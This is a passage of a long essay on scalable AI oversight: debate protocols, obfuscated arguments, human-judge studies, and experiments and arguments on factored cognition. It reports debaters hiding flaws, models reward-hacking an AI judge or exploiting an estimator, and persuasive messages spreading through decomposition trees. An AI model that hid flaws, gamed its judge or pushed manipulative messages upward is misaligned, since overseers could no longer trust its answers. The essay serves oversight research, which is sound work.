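*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped that assumption. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, and the other looks for a faulty step. Hiding a flaw among 1,024 subclaims doesn't help a debater whose opponent can read all of them. If a model has drafted a long contract, the human might read only a few sentences, and that number doesn't grow with the length of the contract. The paper proved that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

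This requires the debaters to write out the full argument, which is often difficult. A physicist may answer a question in a minute by relying on concepts that took years to learn, but an argument that spells everything out for a layperson could take thousands of steps. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that even when a model's own version of a computation is short, the version humans can judge may be too long to produce. Exploring only part of the long version would take less work, but it would also bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

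*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the partial exploration but changed the second debater's job. The prover splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something a human can judge. Along the way, the prover also earns points for predicting inconsistencies between the estimate for a claim and the estimates for its subclaims.

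In the argument with 100 steps and exactly one flaw in an unknown place, the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true and says that one of them must be false. The dishonest prover has successfully hidden the flaw from the estimator but can't locate it either, so any bet against these estimates is a guess and gains nothing on average.

The proof assumes that the honest prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a chain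 of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

For an argument with d levels, the theorem gives these average rewards:

honest prover: at least 1/ρ^(d+1)

any prover: at most P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. A prover who often lies therefore earns less than an honest one, so a system trained to maximise its reward has an incentive to be honest. If the argument is not stable, the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may also lose.

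The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal depends heavily on ρ. Suppose 100 steps are arranged in two levels of ten. If all ten have to hold at each level, ρ is 10, and getting that signal takes roughly 10², or 100, debates. Picking one of the 100 steps at random would work as well. If each level is as robust as the drug example, it takes about 16 debates. So the protocol helps most with conclusions that rest on plenty of separate evidence and does little for long chains of deduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer can check.

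The proof has other limits. The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody could run the procedure that constructs it, because the procedure uses the true answers. The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, computer scientists who later joined the paper, found and fixed the error. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

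Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version, she wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post. She had asked how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a protocol that rejects both does not distinguish them. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because honest experts can usually find a compact and stable argument if they try. Or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters could have found a flaw if one existed. She suspected that the honest debaters in her own experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence.

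An early attempt to train models with the protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages and found that the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the strategies that training finds. The theorem does leave room for such a mismatch, since it describes the best strategies but doesn't guarantee that training will reach them. But the models had only one billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and the prover received at most about 20 updates. The estimator also learned from correct labels instead of being trained on the reward in the theorem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about larger models that follow the protocol more closely.

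Ordinary debate has done better in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post from Google DeepMind, trained models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When a single model tried to please the judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The result suggests that an opponent can make a judge harder to exploit, though the experiment did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

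### Later studies with human judges

Most later experiments with people used short debates that did not split into subclaims. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one and two turns did not make human judges more accurate on hard questions about long reading passages. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong.

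*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the fairest comparison is probably between the final figures, which differ by about nine points. In the best arrangement, several judges voted with different weights, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

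The same study found no consistent benefit when weaker language models were the judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judging model was above a certain level of ability.

Human judges can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Devices such as needless jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. This is a problem for the theorems too, because they assume that humans correctly judge the small questions at the end of a debate.

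These studies measure something different from the experiments of 2019 and 2020. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that the experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes agreed. She wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate and nearly always reach the right answer, and cared less about whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The experiments by Carro and colleagues also fall short. Their judges finished far below the 90% that the OpenAI team had aimed for, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, too few to lay out a hundred-step argument.

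## The case that small trees, weak tools and untrained workers explain the results

Most of the people who ran these experiments thought they had not yet managed to test factored cognition. The workers were new to the task, the software kept changing, and the only trees with published scores had at most two levels. On this reading, a poor result in 2018 or 2019 was roughly what anyone should have expected, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

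This reading is convenient for people who had already made the bet. It also combines three explanations that may not all apply to the same failure, since practice or better software would not always have prevented a failure that more labour would have.

### What went wrong in Relay

In the comments on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), a reader asked what larger question the experiment was meant to help answer. Goldhaber replied that he had wanted a sense of how hard this kind of crowdsourced problem solving is. If it had been easy, Ought might have held competitions between teams to find the best strategies. It wasn't easy, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. He did not think there was much to conclude about the scientific question.

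He did come away with two ideas about design. One was that software should let players hide and reveal information, as outlining programs do when a click on a bullet point opens it as its own page. The other was to decide what each part of a strategy will return before anyone starts on it. A player told to "work on the primes" has to guess what is wanted, but a stranger can write in ten minutes a function that takes a whole number and returns "true" if it is prime.

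The player who faced ten pages of notes with no clear next step lacked both of these. But the same player pointed out that some work is hard to package this way, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

Ought (2018) had already listed some habits that seemed to help, such as spending part of a turn planning for the next player and writing tests for subproblems. A test might have exposed the wrongly marked first digit that survived to the end of the 41-player chain. A commenter went further and proposed that every nth player should only organise the notes. Players had written this rule into at least one of the shared documents, but nobody compared chains that followed such a rule with chains that did not.

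Better notes may not be enough either. Goldhaber and Evans cite *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, which reports an experiment in which people could pass only limited information about using a tool to the next person. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting.

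The case that Relay was too small is easier to check. The average problem got about as much time as one player would have needed alone, and the fifteen with chains of five players or fewer got at most 50 minutes. Dividing the work also adds overhead. In Ought's other early experiment, groups took at least six times as long on a reading question as one person would. If the overhead in Relay was similar, the roughly 70 minutes spent on the average problem was equivalent to about 12 minutes of one person's time, too little for even the easiest problem. So Relay hardly tested the bet's ability claim, which is that a large amount of divided labour can solve a problem too hard for one person.

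A shortage of labour doesn't explain every failure. The 41 players put in nearly seven hours between them, which is worth more than an hour of one person's time even after the same sixfold discount, and they probably failed because of a bug. The album-review tree, which Ought left to grow on its own for two months, did not lack labour either. Anyone defending this reading has to blame the tools or the workers for these two failures.

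### Why the film-review trees gave wrong verdicts

The film-review experiment offers better evidence on this point because Ought examined each wrong verdict and recorded what caused it. For this analysis, Ought used a looser rule than the one that produced its best accuracy figure, counting a step as valid if the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates was above 50%. Under this rule, nine of the 49 trees were false positives (false claims that passed) and twelve were false negatives (true claims that failed). Ought's accuracy figures for the same settings imply eight false positives, so one tree may have been a borderline case.

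A tree could have several causes, so the numbers below add up to more than 21.

| Error | Cause | Trees | Ought's proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Judges overlooked that key evidence was absent | 8 | Rebuttals that make claims; better training |
| False positive | Individual steps were too complex | 8 | Practice; simpler steps in larger trees |
| False positive | Ambiguous or figurative evidence | 3 | Rebuttals that make claims; training |
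| False positive | Main claim not necessarily false | 3 | Several people review each claim |
| False positive | Badly chosen rebuttals | 2 | Review of rebuttals |
| False negative | Ambiguous or indirect evidence | 6 | Deeper trees |
| False negative | Unclear whether the main claim was true | 5 | Review of claims |
| False negative | Tree gave unclear evidence | 3 | Review of trees |
| False negative | Ambiguous or poorly defined claim | 3 | Review of trees |
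| False negative | Overly specific subclaims | 3 | Review of trees |

Ought had not tried any of these repairs and said it could not be confident that they would work.

The false negatives fit this explanation well. Ought numbered the trees, so we can count how the causes overlap. In five of the twelve, the only recorded faults were an unclear main claim or a badly built tree, which a second person might have caught. Five more had such faults along with indirect evidence. Indirect evidence was the only recorded cause in just one, and the remaining one had no recorded cause.

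The nine false positives, the errors Ought most wanted to avoid, are more troubling. Four involved a doubtful main claim or a poor rebuttal, but all four also had a step that was too complex for the judges. In the other five, the judges overlooked missing evidence, usually in a complex step. Reviewing the claims and rebuttals more carefully might not have prevented any of the nine.

Changing the rule that rebuttals had to be quotations is more promising. Without it, the second expert could have pointed out the gap in the argument about the film that China had banned. But free-form rebuttals might not improve the verdicts overall, because an expert who can write anything can also raise plausible doubts about sound steps. The debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments could write their own objections, and the dishonest ones used this effectively.

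### Meaning spread over a whole text

One cause on Ought's list may belong to decomposition itself. Some reviews contained a short quotation q that strongly supported a false claim S, while the full text t cancelled the support:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

In Ought's example, the claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The review calls the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and says the film becomes one about "slumming brats". Various remarks in the review make clear that the reviewer means immature people in their twenties, but those remarks do not fit into a 200-character quotation. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough. In others the relevant context was scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters.

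Scattered context is hard to use because each piece shifts the odds only slightly. Lowering a judge's confidence in a false claim from 60% to 10% means moving from odds of 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 13.5. If the correction is spread evenly over the other 24 passages of 200 characters, each passage shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.11. A judge who sees one of them as a rebuttal should therefore go from 60% to about 57%, and would still accept the false claim despite reasoning perfectly.

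In a tree, twenty-four workers could each estimate the weight of one passage, and another could multiply the results. But Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same step, so they would probably not have detected a factor as small as 1.11. The passages may not have separate weights at all, since a sentence may be ironic solely because of something two paragraphs earlier.

The activists are one of the easier cases. One of them is a college graduate, so a rebuttal could consist of that fact and a quotation supporting it, which another judge could check. Ought's harder example is a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, suffers one indignity after another. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, sits in traffic behind a truck that spews smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her book. The critic's opinion of the film is clear from hardly any sentence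 on its own, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable.

Ought expected larger trees to make room for such nuances. They might, if the meaning survives in a piece of text short enough for one worker to read, such as a paragraph. But if the relevant impression builds up over a 400-page book, adding workers doesn't help unless somebody can put that impression into a short written answer.

### Whether longer arguments would have done better

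Under Ought's rule that every step must pass, larger trees are more likely to fail even when every step is sound. Results from Ought's best settings implied that a sound step passes roughly 81% of the time, and at that rate a sound tree of 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

This treats all steps as equally hard and independent, and that assumption matters a great deal. If the 42% of sound trees that passed did so because every step in them always passes, and the rest could never pass, then well-built trees would keep passing at any length. The error analysis gives this some support, since the faults in badly built trees came from particular experts' choices and not from a steady risk at every step. The next table shows how much repairs could change the results. Its last two rows make the generous assumption that every repaired tree would have passed.

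| Case | True claims accepted | Implied rate per sound step | Sound 20-step trees accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's best settings | 10 of 24 | 81% | under 2% |
| Looser rule used for the error analysis | 12 of 24 | 85% | 4% |
| Looser rule, after repairing the five trees with no other recorded fault | 17 of 24 | 92% | 19% |
| Looser rule, after repairing all ten trees with such a fault | 22 of 24 | 98% | 66% |

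So deeper trees could plausibly have succeeded with careful preparation, but only if nearly all of the repairs had worked, including those in the five trees that also had problems with indirect evidence.

The judges must also reject false claims, and under the looser rule they accepted nine of the 25. If the tree for each false claim had exactly one faulty step, a faulty step passed about 61% of the time, compared with 85% for a sound one. Adding 15 sound steps to every tree would lower the acceptance rates of true and false claims in the same proportion, so an accepted claim would be no more likely to be true. Larger trees help judges tell true claims from false ones only if dividing the argument further makes the faulty step easier to spot.

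More judges per step would not solve the problem either. Adding judges cancels out random mistakes, but the judges also tended to believe false claims, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. That would have been a useful control, because tone doesn't affect whether a sum is correct. If judges had disagreed just as much about sums, the instructions would probably have been the cause.

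### A later test with better decompositions

A later experiment gave human workers much better support. For *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write programs for contest problems and selected 30 that failed at least one test. The model then reorganised each program into small functions, each with a description of its purpose. The researchers ran the old and new versions on test cases to check that the new one kept the original's mistakes.

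Thirty programmers spent 177 hours repairing the programs. Eleven were experts, including six medallists in informatics olympiads, and the other 19 could rarely solve hard problems on the practice site LeetCode. The non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63.3% of the decomposed ones, while the experts fully repaired 56.7% and 90%. Non-experts needed 40 minutes without the decomposition and 12 minutes with it to produce programs that passed 68% of the test cases on average. Decomposition helped most on hard problems and very little on easy ones.

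The researchers did not leave the choice of decomposition to intuition. They scored each one by how well people did when they started from it:

η = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a broken program passes 40% of its tests, and T is 60 minutes. If a decomposition helps someone fix the program completely in 10 minutes, it scores 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. If the repair takes 40 minutes, it scores 36. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4 five pairs of decompositions, with one more helpful than the other in each pair, and programmers' comments on what had helped or hindered them. GPT-4 used these examples to criticise, revise and rank new decompositions.

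When people compared two decompositions without trying to repair either, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 reached 78.1% with the examples. The human result may help explain why good strategies never emerged in Ought's game. Players got feedback, but the game kept changing, and if a good decomposition looks no better than a bad one, it takes careful measurement to tell them apart.

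This result supports the weak-tools explanation about as strongly as a single experiment could. People with the same skills repaired about twice as many programs after somebody improved the way the work was split. But Wen and colleagues imposed no context limit, so every programmer could see the whole problem and the whole program. One decomposition put two special cases into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. A worker who had seen only one of those functions would have had no reason to look for a third. Noticing what is missing was also the most common difficulty for Ought's judges, and this study gives no evidence that isolated workers can do it.

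The study's one result on splitting up the writing itself points slightly the other way. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write decomposed programs from the start, it solved 16.7% of 120 problems, compared with 18.3% when it wrote them normally. The difference is only two problems, so it is weak evidence. The researchers suspected that the model had seen little well-divided code in training. They did not test programs with the subtle errors that a malicious expert would prefer.

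### What would have refuted this reading

Some evidence limits how much workers' lack of training can explain. Barnes was not untrained when she encountered an obfuscated argument, and Ought's own employees also struggled to find good strategies for the album game. Lack of practice therefore explains the results of Relay, where most players took only a few turns, better than it explains the difficulties with supervision.

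Later researchers did recruit skilled people. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judge had not read. Experiments like this can show whether experienced debaters help a judge, but they provide little evidence about experienced workers in a tree, because one judge follows the whole exchange.

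Shah noted in a comment on Harth's preface that Ought had not chosen its tasks so that a failure would be informative. Its experiments could therefore hardly have refuted the view that small trees, weak tools and untrained workers explain the results. For a failure to count strongly against factored cognition, the test needs workers who could do the task alone, enough time to cover the overhead of decomposition, and a prediction made in advance.

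Testing this explanation on the film reviews would have meant setting the threshold beforehand, letting rebuttals make claims, having other people check the main claims, and then comparing trees of one, two and four levels. If small trees, weak tools and untrained workers explain the results, the deeper trees should have done better and let fewer false claims pass. If judges had still overlooked missing evidence at every depth, the most likely explanation would have been that people can't judge an argument well in separate pieces.

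Comparing practised teams with new ones was the obvious way to test whether experience improved results in Relay. Ought was already running Relay with fixed teams at the end of 2018, so it could have compared a team's tenth problem with its first. In 2020 Goldhaber and Evans still wrote that players might get better with experience, so the question remained open.

The test requiring the least labour would have been of Ought's own forecast that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably. One person could answer such a question in minutes, so if a practised group still failed after several hours, the difficulty of the material could not have explained the failure. If a group of ten spent two hours on each question, 20 questions would have taken 400 hours of labour, less than three weeks' work at the rate Ought had reached by October 2019.

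## The case from companies and bureaucracies that cognitive work does not factor

In a 2022 forum post, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several small start-ups, argued that further tests were hardly needed. He wrote that anyone who has done office work at a company with more than a dozen people already knows how badly people split up thinking. He renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and compared debate to a jury trial in which the arguments are too long for any juror to check.

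Wentworth called the post an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. When a reader objected that a one-sided post leaves others to correct its mistakes, he accepted the point but still thought it useful to publish his intuitions quickly.

Wentworth thinks that organisations fail because coordination is scarce, even though most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help. It is hard to draw a boundary between two people's work so that neither has to understand the other's. A decomposition tree needs such a boundary between every worker and the one above, so even the budget tree with 23 workers has 22 boundaries. They cause no trouble there because most of the answers are single numbers.

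He accepts that some work, such as production-line work, splits well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a plan to solve alignment by factoring has to split every subproblem, then the subproblems of those, and so on. If people can't split one of them without missing something crucial, the plan may fail, so examples of tasks that factor well don't answer his objection.

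This argument is strongest against a plan in which the tree has to produce the whole solution. A developer who finds one subproblem that is hard to split could give a single worker a week to solve it, but the record to inspect would be much longer. In factored evaluation, the tree only has to split the question of how good a proposed answer or action is. This is less demanding, although obfuscated arguments suggest that it is still difficult.

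### Ten engineers and a hundred

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection from his experience of engineering in *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (Byrnes, 2021), and repeated it a year later in a comment on Wentworth's post. He grants that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could. In his experience, they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. They need this overlap because abstractions are leaky, so a simple description of one part leaves out details that matter elsewhere. Byrnes expects that the project would collapse if 100 people replaced the ten and each had a tenth of the time, even though the total labour would be the same.

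At his last job, he worked on the algorithms, the users' requirements, the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and the link budget, which adds up a signal's gains and losses on its way to the receiver. He wasn't the best person for each of these. But sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away when somebody realised the users needed something slightly different.

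In a tree, a worker might be asked "Which laser meets these specifications?" and correctly answer that none does. The specifications came from an algorithm that somebody could change, but this worker doesn't know about it. The answer has to reach a worker higher up who knows about both the laser and the algorithm, and that worker has to see what it means from a few hundred characters. This is possible, but it requires somebody to notice a connection that nobody asked about. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues did this when they spotted a missing special case, but they could see the whole program.

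As Byrnes understood it, even the most passionate advocates of factored cognition claimed only that it might work and was worth a try. He found that hard to dispute, but preferred to spend his own time on other things.

One reader of Wentworth's post drew the opposite lesson from companies. The reader wrote that among start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a company's value at sale or public listing rises roughly in line with its number of employees, and that almost all of those worth more than $100 million had over 100 staff. Wentworth replied that success allows a company to hire, so the causation may run the other way, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people put in 100 times as many hours as one person. Factored cognition requires them to succeed without anyone doing a large piece of the work, and companies whose staff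 stay for years provide no evidence that this is possible. Companies also tend to hire where the work can be divided, so the problems that large companies work on are a biased sample.

Another commenter guessed from a handful of mostly programming projects that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people create ten times as much value as one. Under this rule much of the added labor is wasted, but total output still grows. A billion people, about as many as a model would imitate after thirty rounds of iterated amplification, would be worth about 32,000 times as much as one person. The rule is unreliable at that scale, since the projects behind it had at most 100 people. Still, the example shows that diminishing returns count more against the bet's competitiveness claim than against its ability claim.

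When a commenter complained that people could endlessly trade real-world examples for and against factoring, Wentworth answered that the existing world supplies far more evidence than any experiment, and that this evidence takes little effort to gather. He is right about the quantity, but companies almost never use workers who stay for ten minutes and know nothing about the project, because briefing a new person is expensive. A company that hired six newcomers an hour would lose money even if the method worked.

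There are very few observations of what the bet proposes. This helps the bet less than its defenders might like, because companies give their staff far more context than a tree would and still find coordination hard. If a tree's workers resemble people, it is reasonable to expect the tree to do worse than a company. The defenders' best hope is that a tree of models would differ from a company in ways that matter.

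### Relay as confirmation

Wentworth thought Relay had confirmed what companies already showed, but parts of his account don't match the record. He recalls turns of about five minutes, though he warns that he isn't sure, and they were ten minutes long. He also says that Christiano told him about HCH and an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019, and that he asked Christiano what the fallback plan was for when the experiments "inevitably fail completely". Relay was over by then. Ought's *Progress update* (2018), dated December 31, already describes it as an exploratory, short-term project. Christiano may have meant one of Ought's later experiments.

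Wentworth may still have made the forecast without knowing Relay's results, because the full write-up appeared only in July 2020. But he gives no exact prediction, so it's hard to say how accurate he was.

Wentworth's description of what happened comes from one participant. According to this person, the shared document was mostly useless, and players used up their turns catching up and kept repeating work. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in five minutes. Wentworth says this basically matches the official write-up.

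It matches in that players had to catch up on earlier work. But the players solved only four of the 40 problems, so a lone solver could explain at most four successes. In at least one of those, Prize Strings, three players built on one another's work. And if someone solved a problem alone within a single turn, that problem didn't need splitting, so it was a poor test of whether people can split problems.

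Wentworth concludes that the players "utterly failed to factor the problems well". Goldhaber and Evans, who wrote up the experiment, concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient, not that it is much less efficient. Goldhaber could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. Relay's rules also did not require the players to factor anything.

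### A supporter who expected the same result

Relay is even weaker support for Wentworth because Rohin Shah, who was much more hopeful about factored cognition, had also expected it to go badly. Shah replied to the post with a copy of a Facebook comment he had written before anyone had played.

The comment was about the example problem in Shlegeris's original proposal for the game. The player has to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. For example, the digits of 41063625 (345³) can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56623104 (384³) and 66430125 (405³). Shlegeris chose the problem because he didn't know how to solve it, and he was 75% confident he could solve it in five hours.

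Shah thought that ten-minute turns made this problem nearly impossible. He wrote that it would be hard to explain the answer even to a copy of himself, and much harder to explain it to somebody else. He predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would need alone. If he needed about five hours, as Shlegeris did, the relay would take more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. Under his rough model, a relay would never succeed unless one player could solve the whole problem in under ten minutes. He added that the model was wrong because it left out clever strategies that players might develop, but he expected those to take a long time.

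He was more optimistic about a 45-minute problem, because somebody could probably explain the solution in less than ten minutes. Even then, he thought the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out the answer and describe the algorithm for later players to program. This is close to what Wentworth's participant described.

No chain in Relay tested the 50-fold forecast. The longest got nearly seven hours of work, far short of the forecast's 250 hours, which is about five times what all the players spent on all 40 problems. Shah expected failure at this scale but remained hopeful about factored cognition, while Wentworth expected failure because he thought the idea was hopeless. Since both predicted the result, it gives neither of them much reason to change their mind.

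It also means that Shah's explanation of Relay isn't just an excuse made up afterwards, at least if his copy of the comment is accurate. Wentworth accepted it and congratulated him. Shah also said he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, but this is weaker evidence because he looked for a record of having said so at the time and found none.

### Whether copies of a model would work like an office

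One of Shah's three main reasons why a tree of models might do better than a bureaucracy was that the typical employee does not seem to share the goals the organisation is supposed to pursue. Wentworth asked why simulated people would be any different, since most of these proposals train models to imitate humans. Shah replied that he was picturing a system with roughly human competence that is just trying to do its task, without the other things people want. He thought that even copies with ordinary human desires would have less office politics, because they would be identical.

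Shah admitted that his picture does not explain how a developer would get such a system, which he considered the hard part. So this reply depends on the training step producing workers with the right aims.

His second reason was that a developer can teach one elaborate protocol to a single model and use it in every copy. If learning good rules for asking questions and reporting answers takes 100 hours, an office with 1,000 employees would need 100,000 hours, while a developer would need 100. Shah suspected, though not with high confidence, that the Relay players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance.

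Wentworth accepted this difference, but said that if the whole case depends on it, proposals like HCH should put it at the centre and people should already be testing it on humans. That seems fair. Ought came closest to doing this with its contests over album reviews. It found that good strategies did not emerge by themselves, and a protocol that is very easy to copy is useful only once somebody has found it.

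Shah's third reason was size. If each copy can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 workers, or about 10^30. Shah expected the approximation to be rather bad, but thought a group this large could use strategies that no human office can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any proposal by saying the trend might reverse at some enormous size.

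Shah agreed that size only helps if each larger group does at least slightly better than the next smaller one. Small differences compound over many rounds. If each round made the group 1% better on some measure of performance, a hundred rounds would make it 2.7 times as good (1.01^100), while getting 1% worse each round would leave it at 37% of where it started. The important question is whether adding a level to an already large tree improves its answers, and Ought's two-level film-review trees were far too small to show that.

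Shah and Wentworth also imagined working with copies of themselves. Shah thought a coalition of Rohins would do much better than one Rohin if they had time to learn and adapt a protocol. Wentworth imagined that most of his copies would look at HCH and politely refuse to take part. He thought a small team of Johns would do far better than he could alone, and he expected a society of Johns to organise itself into small teams, with forums and bounties for solving problems. But he distrusted this optimism, because he suspected that most people believe a bureaucracy of their own copies would work better than real bureaucracies, and that most of them are wrong. So his objection is to the tree and its short, isolated jobs, while he called copying people "a potential game changer in general".

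### Conflicting interests and persuasive messages

Wei Dai, a cryptographer sceptical of HCH, nonetheless asked why problems caused by conflicting interests should carry over to it. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency in companies and markets to people wanting different things. If everyone in their models had the same goal, most of the costs would disappear, and it would be puzzling why large companies exist. Real organisations also have to limit their use of coordinators, who are expensive, while an HCH tree could add them cheaply.

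Wentworth gave two answers. One is that it is hard to work out which contribution made a result good or bad. Economists usually treat this credit assignment problem as a matter of incentives, but he thinks the missing information matters at least as much. In the start-ups he had worked for, with about 20 people, hardly anyone was trying to take undeserved credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems.

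Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating over what each of them was allowed to do. Then they agreed that anybody could do anything, as long as they worked out their added chance of catching covid and paid the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance. After that, they spent far less time negotiating. So coordination can take a lot of work even among honest people who want the same thing, but a simple rule removed most of that work here, which is roughly what Shah hoped a good protocol would do. Dai agreed that prices carry information, but still wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

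The other answer is that persuasive messages can spread through the tree whether or not they are true. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by an argument. If the argument is convincing, each worker above will pass it on. An enormous tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will reach the top, even if everyone involved is honest and well-meaning.

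Some arithmetic, which is not Wentworth's, shows when this would become a serious problem. Suppose that each worker asks b subquestions, that a worker starts such a message with a small probability ε, and that each worker above passes it on with probability p. The number of messages from level d that reach the final answer is then, on average:

b^d × ε × p^d = ε(bp)^d

Each level contributes bp times as much as the one above it, so contributions shrink with depth if bp is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. With ten subquestions per worker, the threshold is p = 10%. At p = 5%, each level contributes half as much as the one above it. At p = 20%, each contributes twice as much, and even if only one worker in a million starts such a message, about one such message from level 20 alone will reach the top.

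The danger is probably greater than a fixed p suggests, because the messages that survive are the ones people find hardest to ignore. A worker who may answer only with a number or with "true" or "false" cannot pass on an urgent plea, but this protection works only for questions that have such answers. Nobody in the exchange had measured p, although an experimenter could do so by planting irrelevant but persuasive messages in a tree and counting how many get through.

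One commenter replied that HCH could spend more than 99% of its time on robustness, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other. Because the training step would copy the result, this would multiply the human time needed by a constant, but not at every level. Wentworth objected that the tree would have to work out these safeguards itself, and that designing them seems about as hard as the alignment problem. He would be much more optimistic if the workers could run real experiments, because these can expose persuasive falsehoods and a tree that only reads and writes text can't run them.

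### Sandwiching

In his post, Wentworth also made a prediction about a different kind of experiment, now known as sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenter pairs a language model that has broad knowledge with a person who lacks the expertise to solve their own problem, such as someone who needs a program but can't code. Together they have to produce something at least as good as an expert would. The name refers to the model's position between the non-expert and the expert.

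Wentworth loved the idea but disagreed with Cotra that nobody knew how such experiments would turn out. He thought they would go badly, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing with product designers and engineers, and with mortgage salesmen and their customers. Solving this problem would make someone a lot of money, but nobody has found a good general solution.

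A commenter objected that sandwiching is not really a test of factoring, because the experimenter hides the correct answers, lets the non-experts use almost any method they like, and checks how well they did. Splitting up the problem is only one method they might try. The objection seems right. A person who talks to a model for half an hour has no context limit, so the result is evidence about the bet's supervision claim but not much evidence about trees of isolated workers.

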